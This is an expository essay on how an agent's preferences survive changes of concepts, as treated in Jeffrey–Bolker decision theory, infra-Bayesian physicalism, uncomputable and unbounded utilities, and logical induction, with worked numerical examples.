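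Suppose the planner gave a coastal plant a 0.8 probability of running undisturbed, which he valued at 10, and a 0.2 probability of suffering an earthquake, which he valued at 0. The plant was then worth 8. If he now gives a tsunami a probability of 0.1, the other two probabilities shrink to 0.72 and 0.18, keeping their four-to-one ratio. The plant is now worth 7.2 + 0.1z, where z is the value of a tsunami, so it is worth 2.2 if z = −50. His earlier preferences put no limit on z, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the probability of 0.1 either. When the machine split "the vault holds a diamond", the old value of 10 at least constrained the new values in relation to each other.

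An agent can restore such a tie by planning for surprises. London and Mohseni suggest a catch-all event for acts the agent has not yet thought of, so that discovering a new act splits the catch-all. The planner could do the same with "something happens that I haven't thought of". If he valued this event at −5, and tsunamis turned out to make up 40 percent of its probability, values of −12.5 for a tsunami and 0 for the remaining surprises would be consistent with that. But he would first have to value an event whose contents he couldn't imagine, perhaps by recalling how earlier surprises had turned out.

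Suppose a machine built to keep a tank full of caloric becomes certain that there is no caloric. The event "the tank holds caloric" then has probability zero and drops out of its ranking, but other events remain, such as "the water is hot". If the machine had already considered that hot water might contain no caloric, Jeffrey's theory determines what it should do. When an agent learns that an event E is true, its new desirability for any event A is its old desirability for "A and E", apart from a possible shift of the zero point. So the machine now values hot water as much as it previously valued hot water without caloric.

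Before learning that caloric does not exist, the machine had little occasion to settle how much it valued hot water without caloric. Suppose it valued hot water at 10 and was 99.9 percent sure that hot water contains caloric. Values of 10 with caloric and 10 without it average to 10 when weighted by probability, but so do values of 10.01 and 0.01. Two machines with these different values would have behaved almost identically until the discovery. Afterwards, the first would keep heating water, while the second would have almost no reason to.

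The machine may also find that caloric has more than one successor. Energy and entropy each account for some of what chemists once attributed to caloric. If someone mixes hot and cold water in an insulated tank, the energy stays the same and the entropy rises. A machine that transferred its goal to energy would be indifferent to the mixing, while one that transferred it to entropy would favor it. Either machine could have coherent preferences over events.

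### The value of refining one's options

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) proposed two principles for agents who expect to acquire new concepts. As London and Mohseni describe them, an agent's current probability for an event should equal the probability it expects to assign after its awareness grows, and the agent should not expect its preference ranking to change. London and Mohseni built a similar principle into their own model.

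Their agent starts with a coarse collection of events, which is part of a much richer one. It takes an act A and splits it into two versions, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", using a distinction it had not considered before. It doesn't know in advance what the distinction will be, but it has beliefs about how valuable and how probable the two versions will turn out to be. The *refinement reflection principle* requires that the present value of A equal the value the agent expects A to have after the split:

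V(A) = expected value of [q × V(A and B₁) + (1 − q) × V(A and B₂)].

Here q is the probability the agent will assign to B₁, given A, after it makes the split. An agent that expected A to look worse on closer inspection would violate the principle, and should lower its estimate of A now.

Suppose an act A is worth 5, and the agent expects to find two equally likely versions of it worth 8 and 2. If it does A without refining it, it may end up with either version, and the average is 5. If it refines A first, it can choose the version worth 8, so it expects to gain 3. London and Mohseni proved that, in general, an agent's expected value is strictly higher after refining its best act than before, provided the agent satisfies the reflection principle and thinks the two versions might differ in value. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers exceeds any weighted average of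 them.

Refinement takes time and effort, so the agent should stop eventually. If each refinement takes the same effort and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is worth at least as much as the effort. If the expected gains are 3, 1 and 0.3 and the effort is valued at 0.5 each time, it would refine twice.

The theorem applies only to distinctions the agent can act on. Someone who splits "I take the train" into taking the quiet carriage and taking an ordinary one can pick the better option. If they split it into a punctual trip and a late one, they can't choose which one they get. So the theorem doesn't help the diamond machine unless the machine can choose which isotope to use.

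The conditions also don't restrict where the new values come from. Suppose the machine can choose the isotope and plans to settle its values by tossing a coin. If the coin lands heads, it will value light diamonds at 11 and heavy ones at 1. If it lands tails, it will value them at 9 and 19. The expected value of each kind is still 10, so the machine satisfies the reflection principle. It expects to make whichever kind it then values more, which gives it 11 or 19, an average of 15, so by the theorem it should want to toss the coin. Yet the toss would teach it nothing about what it values. London and Mohseni have in mind an agent that makes its existing commitments more precise, but their formal conditions don't distinguish this from the coin toss.

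The reflection principle also achieves less than they claim. They write that it satisfies both of Steele and Stefánsson's principles. Suppose an agent values A at 5 and its rival at 4.9. The agent thinks that a closer look will lower A's value to 4.8 with probability 0.9 and raise it to 6.8 with probability 0.1. A's expected value is still 5, as the reflection principle requires, but the agent thinks it will very likely come to prefer the rival. If "expect" means "think likely", the agent expects its ranking to change.

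In setting up their model, London and Mohseni rank acts by probability times desirability, whereas Jeffrey ranks them by desirability alone. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will do A, which has a desirability of 5, and its only alternative is worth 0. The product for A is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the agent then divides A into two versions, and the better one has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of 8, the product for that version is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so refining A would appear to do harm. The theorem and its proof use desirabilities, so the result stands.

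In a footnote they also state that Bolker's theorem fixes an agent's desirabilities except for the choice of zero and unit. Bolker allowed more alternatives, since the same ranking can also fit a different probability function paired with a suitably different desirability function. This doesn't affect the proof, which takes one such pair as given.

Savage's framework can also be extended to handle new concepts. Dietrich replaced its single set of states and single set of outcomes with a pair of sets for each context. He showed that six axioms characterise an agent that maximises expected utility in every context and revises its utilities and probabilities by definite rules. When the context changes, unaffected outcomes keep the relative spacing of their utilities, and unaffected events keep the ratios of their probabilities. These rules don't determine the utility of a newly conceived outcome,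 which is just as open in Jeffrey's theory. London and Mohseni suspect that they could prove similar results in Savage's framework too.

### Kosoy's alternative

Kosoy agreed with Demski that an agent shouldn't have to know fundamental physics before it can have goals, but thought Jeffrey's theory only hinted at how to avoid this. Kosoy also thought Demski had not shown that logical induction, a method of setting probabilities by a simulated betting market, could supply the missing language for events and rule for updating desirabilities. The cases above partly support Kosoy. Jeffrey's theory does have an updating rule for events the agent has already considered, but for events it has only just conceived, the theory provides only the averaging formula, which rarely settles their values.

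Kosoy also argued that the theory is unnecessary, because an agent can keep its utility function if it defines the function on its own large-scale concepts. Someone who cares about people has some model of what a person is, however complicated and hard to write down, and their utility function is defined in terms of that model. Learning about atoms gives them a more detailed account of how people and other large-scale things behave, but doesn't change their utility function. A diamond machine of this kind would value both isotopes equally unless its original concept of diamond distinguished them.

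Demski worried that such an agent would have no probabilities for the microscopic details its concepts leave out. It might then plan for the worst case and avoid any experiment that created unfamiliar conditions, in case the experiment destroyed the world. Kosoy replied that the agent would also consider more detailed hypotheses that assign probabilities to those details, and Demski accepted the answer.

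Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a version of this idea called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy discussed in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of the usual one. It doesn't treat any of them as more likely than another, and it chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

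In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, "physicalism" means that the agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs. The paper uses the example of 7 × 9. The universe runs this computation if something physical depends on the answer, for example if someone works it out on a calculator or lays out objects in a seven-by-nine grid. The agent has joint beliefs about physics and the results of computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses them to derive which computations the universe runs. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, the beliefs that go into the bridge transform change, but the utility function needs no translation because its inputs are still facts about computations. Two agents with different sensors and limbs can also share a utility function, which is useful if one is a person and the other an AI.

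To build a diamond machine in this way, programmers would pick a theory of physics in which diamond has a clear definition, such as a theory of atoms, and write a program that works out how such a world develops. A history that contains diamond counts as real if the universe runs the corresponding part of the program, whether through quantum fields or anything else. How to do this when the chosen theory involves chance is still an open problem.

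Kosoy and Appel considered giving each physical theory its own translation into the concepts the agent cares about, much as de Blanc did. They rejected this because their agents favour hypotheses that are simple to state. Once a hypothesis includes a rule for finding paperclips among quantum fields, it takes little extra complexity to add that a constant of nature will double if every paperclip is red. The agent would therefore assign too high a probability to that absurd possibility.

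A concept that refers to nothing real, such as caloric, is still awkward for their theory. A machine that wanted caloric would have to check whether the universe runs the equations for a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones and is never created or destroyed. Heat passing along an iron bar follows such equations quite well, but friction doesn't, because it produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. The machine would need some way to decide how much of the old theory has to hold before caloric counts as real.

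The original version also had a serious drawback, which Kosoy acknowledged. Under its *monotonicity principle*, additional computations in the universe can never make an agent worse off. The destruction of everything is therefore the worst possible outcome, and creating another, disconnected world can never make things worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, no outcome is worse than death. People can easily imagine, however, lives and worlds they think would be worse than nothing.

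The principle follows from the way the bridge transform treats ignorance. Suppose an agent wants to prevent a computation that amounts to a mind in agony. A closer look at the world might always reveal further computations at a smaller scale, so the agent can never rule out that this one is already running. Since it judges each option by the worst case it can't rule out, it counts the agony as happening whatever it does, and has no reason to prevent it. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses, including that people are not perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the formalism, and that one should accept the conclusion.

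In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the principle. The new bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe computes as little as the agent's beliefs about physics allow. An agent can now believe that a program isn't running and prefer that it doesn't run. But the new transform also introduces a fault. If the agent knows nothing about how physics and computation are related, the new transform makes it confident that they have no connection, whereas the old one left every possibility open. If the agent later learns more, it may have to admit possibilities it had ruled out when it knew less.

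Kosoy had asked Demski for theorems that could guide an agent's actions, but infra-Bayesian physicalism still lacked some of the most important ones. The same essay calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Nobody had yet proved that a physicalist agent would learn from experience well enough to limit its losses. Even so, infra-Bayesian physicalism is a worked-out counterexample to the claim that an agent has to give up its utility function to survive a change of ontology.

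### Values that span several ontologies

Demski doubted that any single set of large-scale concepts would be enough for human values. People switch between ways of describing the world, and they value things in each. He gave two contrasting examples. In a rough version of classical economics, only individuals have utility, and markets set the rate at which one person's gains trade off against another's. In a hippie's picture, people and places have good or bad energy, and two people can be on the same wavelength. Someone might see value in both and want to reconcile them.

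Demski thought that reconciling the two pictures takes philosophical work. Treating them as rival hypotheses and giving each a probability doesn't work, because they mostly describe different things. Keeping only what they have in common doesn't work either. He also saw no reason why the philosophical work should ever be finished. If it never is, the person will never arrive at a fixed list of entities on which to define a utility function, though they can have preferences at every stage.

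Event preferences suit this picture in one respect, because events from both ways of talking can belong to the same collection. Suppose someone planning a party values "every guest enjoys it" and "the party has good energy" at 8 each, and thinks that if either is true, the other is true with probability 0.75. By the averaging formula, if both together are worth 10, each without the other must be worth 2, since 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. If both together are worth 8, each without the other is also worth 8. In the first case the person wants enjoyment and good energy together, and in the second either one is enough. The formula allows both cases, so the person still has to work out which of them they believe, which is the philosophical work Demski had in mind.

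Kosoy asked why a theory of rational agents should reconcile the two pictures, since what preferences an ideal agent can have is a separate question from what preferences people have. People are only partly coherent, and Kosoy saw no reason to expect a principle of rationality to tell them how to combine economics with good energy. Kosoy argued that an AI should instead treat human preferences as changing over time, and learn from people how they change. This keeps the theory of ideal agents simple, but it doesn't remove Demski's difficulty for an AI meant to serve people. The AI would have to predict how people will revise their concepts, and if they never stop revising them, there may be no final utility function for it to learn.

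## Preferences about infinite futures, and whether they can be computed

People can care about whether something ever happens, with no deadline. Someone may want humanity never to die out, or want an old quarrel to end eventually. Reductive utility excludes many such preferences because it requires a program that can compute the utility of any complete world. Demski counted this against reductive utility and argued that an agent with preferences about events avoids the difficulty. Both this argument and his answer to an old puzzle about lotteries with unlimited prizes depend on whether probabilities have to add up over infinitely many cases.

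### What a program can read

We can write a history of the world as an endless string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 if the agent presses a certain button that day and a 0 if it doesn't. A program that computes a history's utility to within some margin of error has to stop, so it reads only finitely many digits and gives the same output for every history that starts with those digits. A computable utility function must therefore be *continuous*, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility.

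Some preferences about an endless future meet this condition. Suppose a first press on day 1 is worth 10, a first press on day 2 is worth 5, and the value keeps halving each day. Never pressing is worth 0. To compute the utility to within 0.1, a program needs to read at most seven digits. If all seven are zeros, the most the agent can still get is 10/128, or about 0.08, so the program can output 0 and stop.

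The example in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* does not meet it. The agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button, however late, and −10 if it never does. Suppose a program could compute this to within 1. Given the history with no presses, it would have to stop after reading some finite number of zeros, say 50, and output roughly −10. If the first press instead came on day 51, the program would read the same 50 zeros and again output roughly −10, but the right answer would be 10. The same argument works for any number of zeros. Demski took the example from the *procrastination paradox*, a puzzle about an agent that can always put off a task for another day because it expects to do it later.

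A supporter of reductive utility could welcome the result, since it removes a paradox. Kosoy doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and thought it wiser to understand the computable ones first. But some of the excluded preferences are ordinary. One commenter imagined a computer that runs some program and rewards its owner if the program ever halts. The owner would hope that the program halts, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs halt.

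Another commenter said the problem came from how Demski had described the histories. If only the button matters, two outcomes are enough, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", and a program can easily compute the utility. Demski answered that the agent sees the button one day at a time, so its model of the world has to include days. He then asked for a way of writing histories as strings that makes the example computable, covers every history, and gives every string a meaning. Adding a digit at the front that is 1 if the agent ever presses makes the utility easy to compute, but a 1 followed by endless zeros then describes no history. That string could stand for some arbitrary history, such as a press on day 1, but then no program could always tell from a string whether the agent pressed on day 1, even though the agent can see this.

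### Updating an expectation

Demski's main reply was that the agent can choose between "I press today" and "I wait" with only a probability that it will ever press, which it can update each day.

Suppose it gives "never" a probability of 1/4 and "the first press comes on day n" a probability of (3/4) × 2^(−n). The probabilities for days 1, 2, 3 and so on are then 3/8, 3/16, 3/32 and so on, which add up to 3/4. The desirability of the whole prospect is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = 5.

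Now three days pass without a press. Initially, the probability of a press after day three was 3/32, and the probability of no press ever was 8/32. The chance of ever pressing is therefore now 3/11, or about 0.27, and the desirability is 10 × 3/11 − 10 × 8/11, or about −4.5. After ten days without a press, the desirability is about −9.9. In general, the chance of a press after n days without one is 3/(3 + 2^n). These calculations need only basic arithmetic, although no program can compute the underlying utility function.

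Demski noted that this agent would press the button immediately, because pressing is worth 10 and the prospect as a whole is worth less. He meant the example only to show how an agent can coherently update a discontinuous preference, and did not claim to have solved the procrastination paradox.

The sums also don't depend on Jeffrey's theory. An ordinary utility function that assigns 10 or −10 to each complete history would give the same results, and Demski acknowledged that the standard framework allows this. So the example counts against requiring a utility function to be computable, but not against utility functions themselves.

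### Kosoy's random program

Kosoy asked how often an agent with an uncomputable utility function would still have computable expectations, and gave a case where it would not. At the beginning of time, a computer program is chosen at random. The button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. One can compute the probability of a press on day n to any precision by running enough of the most likely programs for n steps. In this sense, the probability distribution over histories is computable.

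The chance that the button *ever* goes down is the chance that a random program halts. Mathematicians call this number Chaitin's constant, and nobody can compute it to arbitrary precision, because anyone who could would be able to tell which programs halt. To test a program that comes up one time in a thousand, they would run all the programs side by side, adding up the chances of those that halt, until the total was less than one in a thousand short of Chaitin's constant. If the program was still running at that point, it would never halt, because adding its chance would take the total above Chaitin's constant.

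If C is Chaitin's constant, the prospect is worth 10C − 10(1 − C), or 20C − 10, which no program can compute either. Demski's agent needed only simple arithmetic because its probabilities for the remaining days had a simple sum.

Kosoy's example relies on *countable additivity*, a rule that Demski rejected. Under this rule, if the events in an infinite list are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Ordinary additivity requires this only for finite lists. Demski held that Jeffrey's axioms do not include countable additivity, and he regarded the rule as the source of the computational difficulty.

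Without the rule, a program can value Kosoy's prospect. Suppose at least a tenth of the probability belongs to programs that plainly run forever, so that the chance of a press is below 0.9. The agent can keep the computable chances for individual days and assign 0.9 to "the button is pressed at some time" and 0.1 to "never". No finite sum of the daily chances contradicts this assignment. The prospect is then worth 8, and the agent can update this value every day.

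The probabilities for the individual days add up to less than 0.9, so some probability is left over for a press that will come, but not on any day one could name. Demski compared such beliefs to nonstandard numbers. Mathematicians can suppose without contradiction that some whole numbers are larger than 1, 2, 3 and all the rest. In the same way, he argued, an agent can coherently keep believing that it will press the button even if it never does.

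### Whether the axioms require countable additivity

Demski is wrong about Bolker's axioms. Peter Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of theories of this kind up to 1980, states that the probability P and the function v (probability times desirability) in Bolker's theorem are both countably additive. Countable additivity is not one of the axioms, but it follows from continuity and the completeness of the collection of events.

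To see why, take an agent that breaks the rule. It gives "never" a probability of 1/4 and a first press on day n a probability of (1/2) × 2^(−n). The probabilities for the individual days add up to 1/2, but the agent gives "I press at some time" a probability of 3/4. The prospect is again worth 5 at the start, but after three days without a press it is worth about 1.1. Its value then falls towards 0 instead of −10, because the extra 1/4 isn't assigned to any particular day, so no number of days without a press can rule it out.

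The event "I first press on day 1, or never" is worth 0, because each half has a probability of 1/4. Adding "I first press after day n" gives a larger event that is always worth more than 3.3, since the added part is worth 10 and its probability never drops below 1/4. This larger event shrinks as n grows. In a complete collection, "I press at some time" is just the "or" of all the days, so in the limit nothing of the added part remains and the event becomes "day 1, or never".

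Bolker's continuity axiom forbids this combination. "I first press on day 1 or day 2, or never" is worth 2, and "never" is worth −10, so "day 1, or never" ranks between them. By continuity, the shrinking event must eventually rank between them too. But its value stays above 3.3, so the axiom is violated unless the left-over probability is zero.

A similar result holds for theories that start by ranking events by likelihood. Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, proved that a continuity condition of this type guarantees a unique countably additive probability even if some events cannot be split, provided those events are not too likely. So the rule does not come from Bolker's assumption that every event can be split.

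Jeffrey's 1978 axioms do not support Demski's claim either. As Fishburn reports, Jeffrey let events have probability zero, ranking them equal to the event that is always true, but he kept a continuity axiom much like Bolker's and reached essentially the same representation. Demski's claim holds for a weaker theory, which takes probabilities and desirabilities as given instead of deriving them from a ranking, and requires only that they obey the averaging formula. Zoltan Domotor found conditions under which a ranking of finitely many events has a representation of Jeffrey's kind, but Fishburn thought the main condition had little intuitive appeal.

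Demski's calculation for the button holds in both theories because its probabilities are countably additive. Kosoy's counterexample applies to Bolker's theory, in which the probability of a press must equal Chaitin's constant. An agent that follows the weaker theory can avoid the counterexample, but only by assigning a press too high a probability and never fully correcting it, however long the button goes unpressed.

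An example of a type devised by the probabilist Lester Dubins illustrates a further problem. An agent knows that a machine will press the button some day, and thinks it equally likely to be of type A or type B. For type A, the chance of a first press on day n is 2^(−n). For type B, the agent gives each day one hundredth of that chance and does not assign the remaining 0.99 to any particular day. Whichever day the first press comes, it will be a hundred times as likely under A as under B. The agent therefore already knows that it will end up about 99 percent sure of A, even though it now thinks the two types equally likely.

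A bookmaker can profit from that. The agent will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the machine is of type B, and after the press it will sell the ticket back for a cent. According to its own beliefs, it is certain to lose 49 cents. Demski was right that no agent can enforce countable additivity with finitely many checks, but a bookmaker needs only two trades to exploit an agent that violates it.

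### When there is no best policy

Kosoy also objected that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy, meaning no best rule for what to do in each situation. The button example does have one, since pressing on any day earns the full 10. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with no best policy. An agent that first acts at step t receives 1 − 1/t, so acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing.

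Demski settled for a limit on how much the agent loses. Such a limit is easy to get in this example, because an agent that acts at step 100 as planned does at most 0.01 worse than it would under any other plan. He hoped to find a similar limit in general, modeled on the theory in which a betting market sets the agent's expectations. He allowed discontinuous utilities because people might have such preferences, and he did not want a theory of rationality to rule them out in advance.

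Demski conceded that there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will put something off forever. He would therefore rely on human judgement for an AI, and call it misaligned if people who looked at its behaviour would tell it to push the button now, whatever it expects to do later. This is a reasonable test for a system under supervision, but it moves the hard judgement from the agent to its supervisors. He also admitted that he had done nothing yet to confirm his hunch that the wider class of preferences would help prove guarantees about learning.

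Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI, Hutter's idealised reward-maximising agent, by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous, non-negative utility function. They showed that a best policy then always exists.

However, continuity did not make the agent's expectations computable. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of every program that might be producing its observations. Some of these programs stop making predictions, and no algorithm can remove them all. So the agent's probabilities for what comes next can add to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what follows.

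Wyeth and Hutter modelled ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation wherever the predictions stop. They proved that if a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, a program can also approximate the best achievable expected value from below. Such a program outputs better and better lower bounds without indicating how close they are to the true value. If missing probability is instead treated as death, such a program may not exist, for instance when some rewards are negative.

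The two readings can also recommend different actions. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its face value, the second for a quarter, and so on. If an ending is read as death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If an ending is read as ignorance, the worst the agent can assume after it is a reward of 1 at each step, because 1 is the smallest reward. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it.

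The button's utility function fits this scheme except that it is not continuous. Once 10 is added to make it non-negative, a program can approximate it from below by outputting 0 until it reads a press and 20 from then on. A commenter on Demski's essay had proposed a similar standard, which requires only that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right utility. Wyeth and Hutter plan to study utility functions that are harder to compute than those they have covered so far.

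### Lotteries with unlimited prizes

A computable utility function on endless strings also has to be bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed numbers. If it were unbounded, it would be unbounded on the strings that start with 0 or on those that start with 1. We can choose a first digit for which it is unbounded, then a second digit in the same way, and so on. This produces a string for which no finite number of initial digits narrows the utility down to a finite range, so the function is not continuous there and therefore not computable.

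Unbounded utilities cause trouble even for an agent with unlimited computing power. In the St Petersburg lottery, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2^n units of utility if the first head comes on toss n. That outcome has probability 2^(−n), so each possible n adds 1 to the expected utility. The total is infinite, so the agent would value the lottery more than any prize it could win.

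In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano showed that the problem arises even without calculating expected utilities. His argument uses a list of prizes, the first of which is better than nothing. Each later prize is so much better than the one before that the agent prefers a 50% chance of it, and otherwise nothing, to the previous prize for certain. Christiano added a dominance principle, which says that replacing every result of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, even if it has infinitely many results.

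These assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a lottery yields nothing with probability 1/3, the first prize with probability 1/3, the second with 1/6, the third with 1/12, and so on, halving each time. Now suppose "nothing" is replaced with the first prize, and each prize is replaced with an even chance of the next prize or nothing. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better. The prizes had a total probability of 2/3, so the chance of nothing is again half of that, or 1/3. The chance of the first prize is 1/3, that of the second is 1/6, and so on. The new lottery is therefore identical to the original, although the assumptions require it to be better.

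Broome explains that in Jeffrey's theory one cannot construct a St Petersburg lottery at will, because events keep the probabilities that the agent actually gives them. The theory therefore allows unbounded desirabilities, which Broome says other decision theories rule out. But averaging also requires v, probability times desirability, to be finite for every event. If an agent obeys Bolker's axioms and has no upper limit on how desirable it finds prizes, it must give the genuine St Petersburg lottery zero probability, because multiplying the lottery's infinite expectation by any positive probability, even one in a billion, would make v infinite.

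The agent can still play at a casino that advertises the lottery if it doubts the larger payouts enough. Suppose it thinks the casino will honour a prize of 2^n with probability 0.75^n and will otherwise pay nothing. The proposition "the first head comes on toss n" is then worth 2^n × 0.75^n = 1.5^n, which still grows without limit. Weighted by the probability of each proposition, these values sum to 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3.

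Desirabilities with no upper limit need not reflect an extreme kind of desire. Broome points out that if desirabilities are unbounded in only one direction, Bolker's theorem always allows a bounded set that fits the same preferences when paired with different probabilities. For the gambler at the casino, one can replace each desirability V with 4 − 16/(V + 1), which never reaches 4, and multiply each event's probability by (V + 1)/4. The chance of collecting 1,024 then rises from about 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 71, and its desirability falls to just under 4, but the ranking of events stays exactly the same. Desirabilities that are unbounded in both directions cannot be made bounded in this way.

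Demski drew a different lesson from infinite lotteries, arguing that their value is partly subjective even after the agent has settled the value of every finite part. Suppose the agent trusts the casino completely and decides that the St Petersburg lottery is worth 20. The averaging formula then requires it to value continuing at 2^n × (20 − n) after n tails in a row. That is 0 after 20 tails and about −2.1 million after 21. At that point, an agent that has followed the formula throughout would pay a large sum to stop playing, even though the smallest prize it can still win is about 4.2 million.

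Demski saw that if continuing must have positive value whenever the agent can still win something, then the lottery must be worth more than every whole number, so no real number can be its value. An agent can accept this and give up continuity, or keep continuity and deny that such lotteries are possible. Demski preferred to give up continuity. He thought it was poorly motivated as a condition on every rational mind, though he allowed that people might satisfy it in practice.

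His claim that the value is open, like his claim about countable additivity, holds only if averaging is the sole constraint. Under Bolker's axioms, the finite parts of a lottery determine its value whenever it has one, as they did for the doubtful casino. The genuine lottery, for example, can't be worth 20. A head on toss 5 is worth 32, so if the whole lottery were worth 20, continuity would require the value of "heads within the first n tosses" to stay below 32 once n is large enough. But that value is always more than n, so it grows past 32.

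An agent can give up continuity and still have countably additive probabilities. The agent that values the lottery at 20 gives the tosses their usual chances, which add up to 1, so Dubins's bets would not work on it. Its v, however, is not countably additive. The agent avoids Christiano's contradiction because averaging, unlike his dominance principle, covers only finitely many cases at a time.

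## The logical induction version, in which a betting market sets values

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski used the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms mainly as an illustration. He favours a weaker standard, under which an agent may change its expectations in any way, provided nobody can too easily exploit them with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look acceptable to the agent but together lose it money. Logical induction makes this standard precise by treating the agent's expectations as prices in a betting market.

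### Changing one's mind by thinking

Bolker's axioms describe an agent with nothing left to work out, whose ranking is consistent and covers every event in the collection. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace the problem with such idealized agents to a basic law of probability: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies every true statement of arithmetic. Anyone who obeyed the law would therefore have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

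The same problem affects values. Suppose a ticket is worth 10 if some remote digit of π is a 7, and 0 otherwise. A fully coherent agent must value the ticket at either 10 or 0. A person with no time to compute the digit would sensibly value it at about 1. If they later computed the digit, their valuation would change to 10 or 0, even though they had observed nothing new about the world.

Jeffrey thought that people could reasonably change their minds without learning anything for certain, a view he called *radical probabilism*. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, under this view there is also no ideal, unbiased starting point for learning. The usual updating rule, in which an agent learns that an event is true and keeps its beliefs about what follows from that event, is right only in special cases.

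Demski defended the view in August 2020 with an imagined argument between Jeffrey and a dogmatic opponent, who looks for something certain in a glimpse of a piece of cloth. Suppose a buyer values green cloth at 10 and blue cloth at 2, and thinks the two colours equally likely, so the cloth is worth 6 to them. A glimpse in poor light raises their probability of green to 0.7 without making them certain of either colour, and the cloth is now worth 7.6. If they also begin to wonder whether green cloth fades, the value they place on green cloth changes too.

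If an agent may revise its beliefs this freely, we need a way to tell which revisions are reasonable. The traditional test uses a bookmaker who knows the agent's present beliefs but not how the world will turn out or what the agent will believe later. The agent fails if the bookmaker can guarantee a profit. Demski pointed out that this limit on the bookmaker's knowledge makes little sense once we take thinking into account, because the outcome and the agent's future beliefs may follow by computation from what the bookmaker already knows. Logical induction instead limits how much the bookmaker can compute, and the agent fails only if the bookmaker can make unlimited profits.

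### Prices, traders and exploitation

In the market, each statement in a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the agent sets a price for each share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents means the agent gives the statement a probability of one half. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps adding proved statements to a list. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this process to mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database.

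A trader is a strategy for placing orders each day based on the history of prices. Only traders that a program can run in polynomial time matter, meaning that the program's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's performance is measured by the value of its holdings in every world that fits the statements established so far, where a world assigns true or false to every statement. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without any upper limit. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

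Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof arrives, the trader risks losing 50 cents a day. After that, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader has taken a limited risk and gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose that "A or B" has a proof but neither A nor B does. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, although nobody will ever know which statement is true. Because the definition counts this as a profit, a market can trade in values that nobody can check.

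Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute prices of this kind. They require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would profit whatever price the agent set. If the trader's orders change continuously, there is a price between buying and selling at which the trader does nothing. The program merges the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader has almost nothing to gain.

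### Shares of utility

Demski's agent has a *logically uncertain variable* in place of a utility function. Such a variable is a description that picks out exactly one number, which the agent may not know. An easy example is "the positive number whose square is 9". Utility could be another such number, and traders in the market would bet on its value.

Traders can bet on utility through statements about its size. Suppose utility must be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the prices of "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3" are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The expected utility is the sum of these prices, 1.7. Demski also suggested trading shares of utility directly, with each share paying $U, where U is the utility that finally results.

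Suppose an agent is deciding whether to pull a lever, and U lies between 0 and 10. The market offers these shares:

| Share | What it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | $1 if the agent pulls the lever | $0.40 |
| Utility if pulled | $U if the agent pulls it, otherwise nothing | $2.40 |
| Utility if not pulled | $U if the agent leaves it alone, otherwise nothing | $3.00 |
| Utility | $U | $5.40 |

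A trader who thinks pulling the lever is a good idea can buy one "utility if pulled" share and sell six lever shares. The purchase costs $2.40, and the sale brings in the same amount. If the agent leaves the lever alone, nobody owes anything. If it pulls the lever, the trader receives $U and pays $6, so they profit if U is above 6. Together, the two trades are a conditional bet on "utility if I pull the lever", at a price of 6.

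That price is the desirability of pulling the lever, 2.40/0.40, or 6. It has the same form as Bolker's v(A)/P(A), where v(A) is the price of the conditional utility share and P(A) is the price of the lever share. The desirability of leaving the lever alone is 3.00/0.60, or 5, so the agent should pull it.

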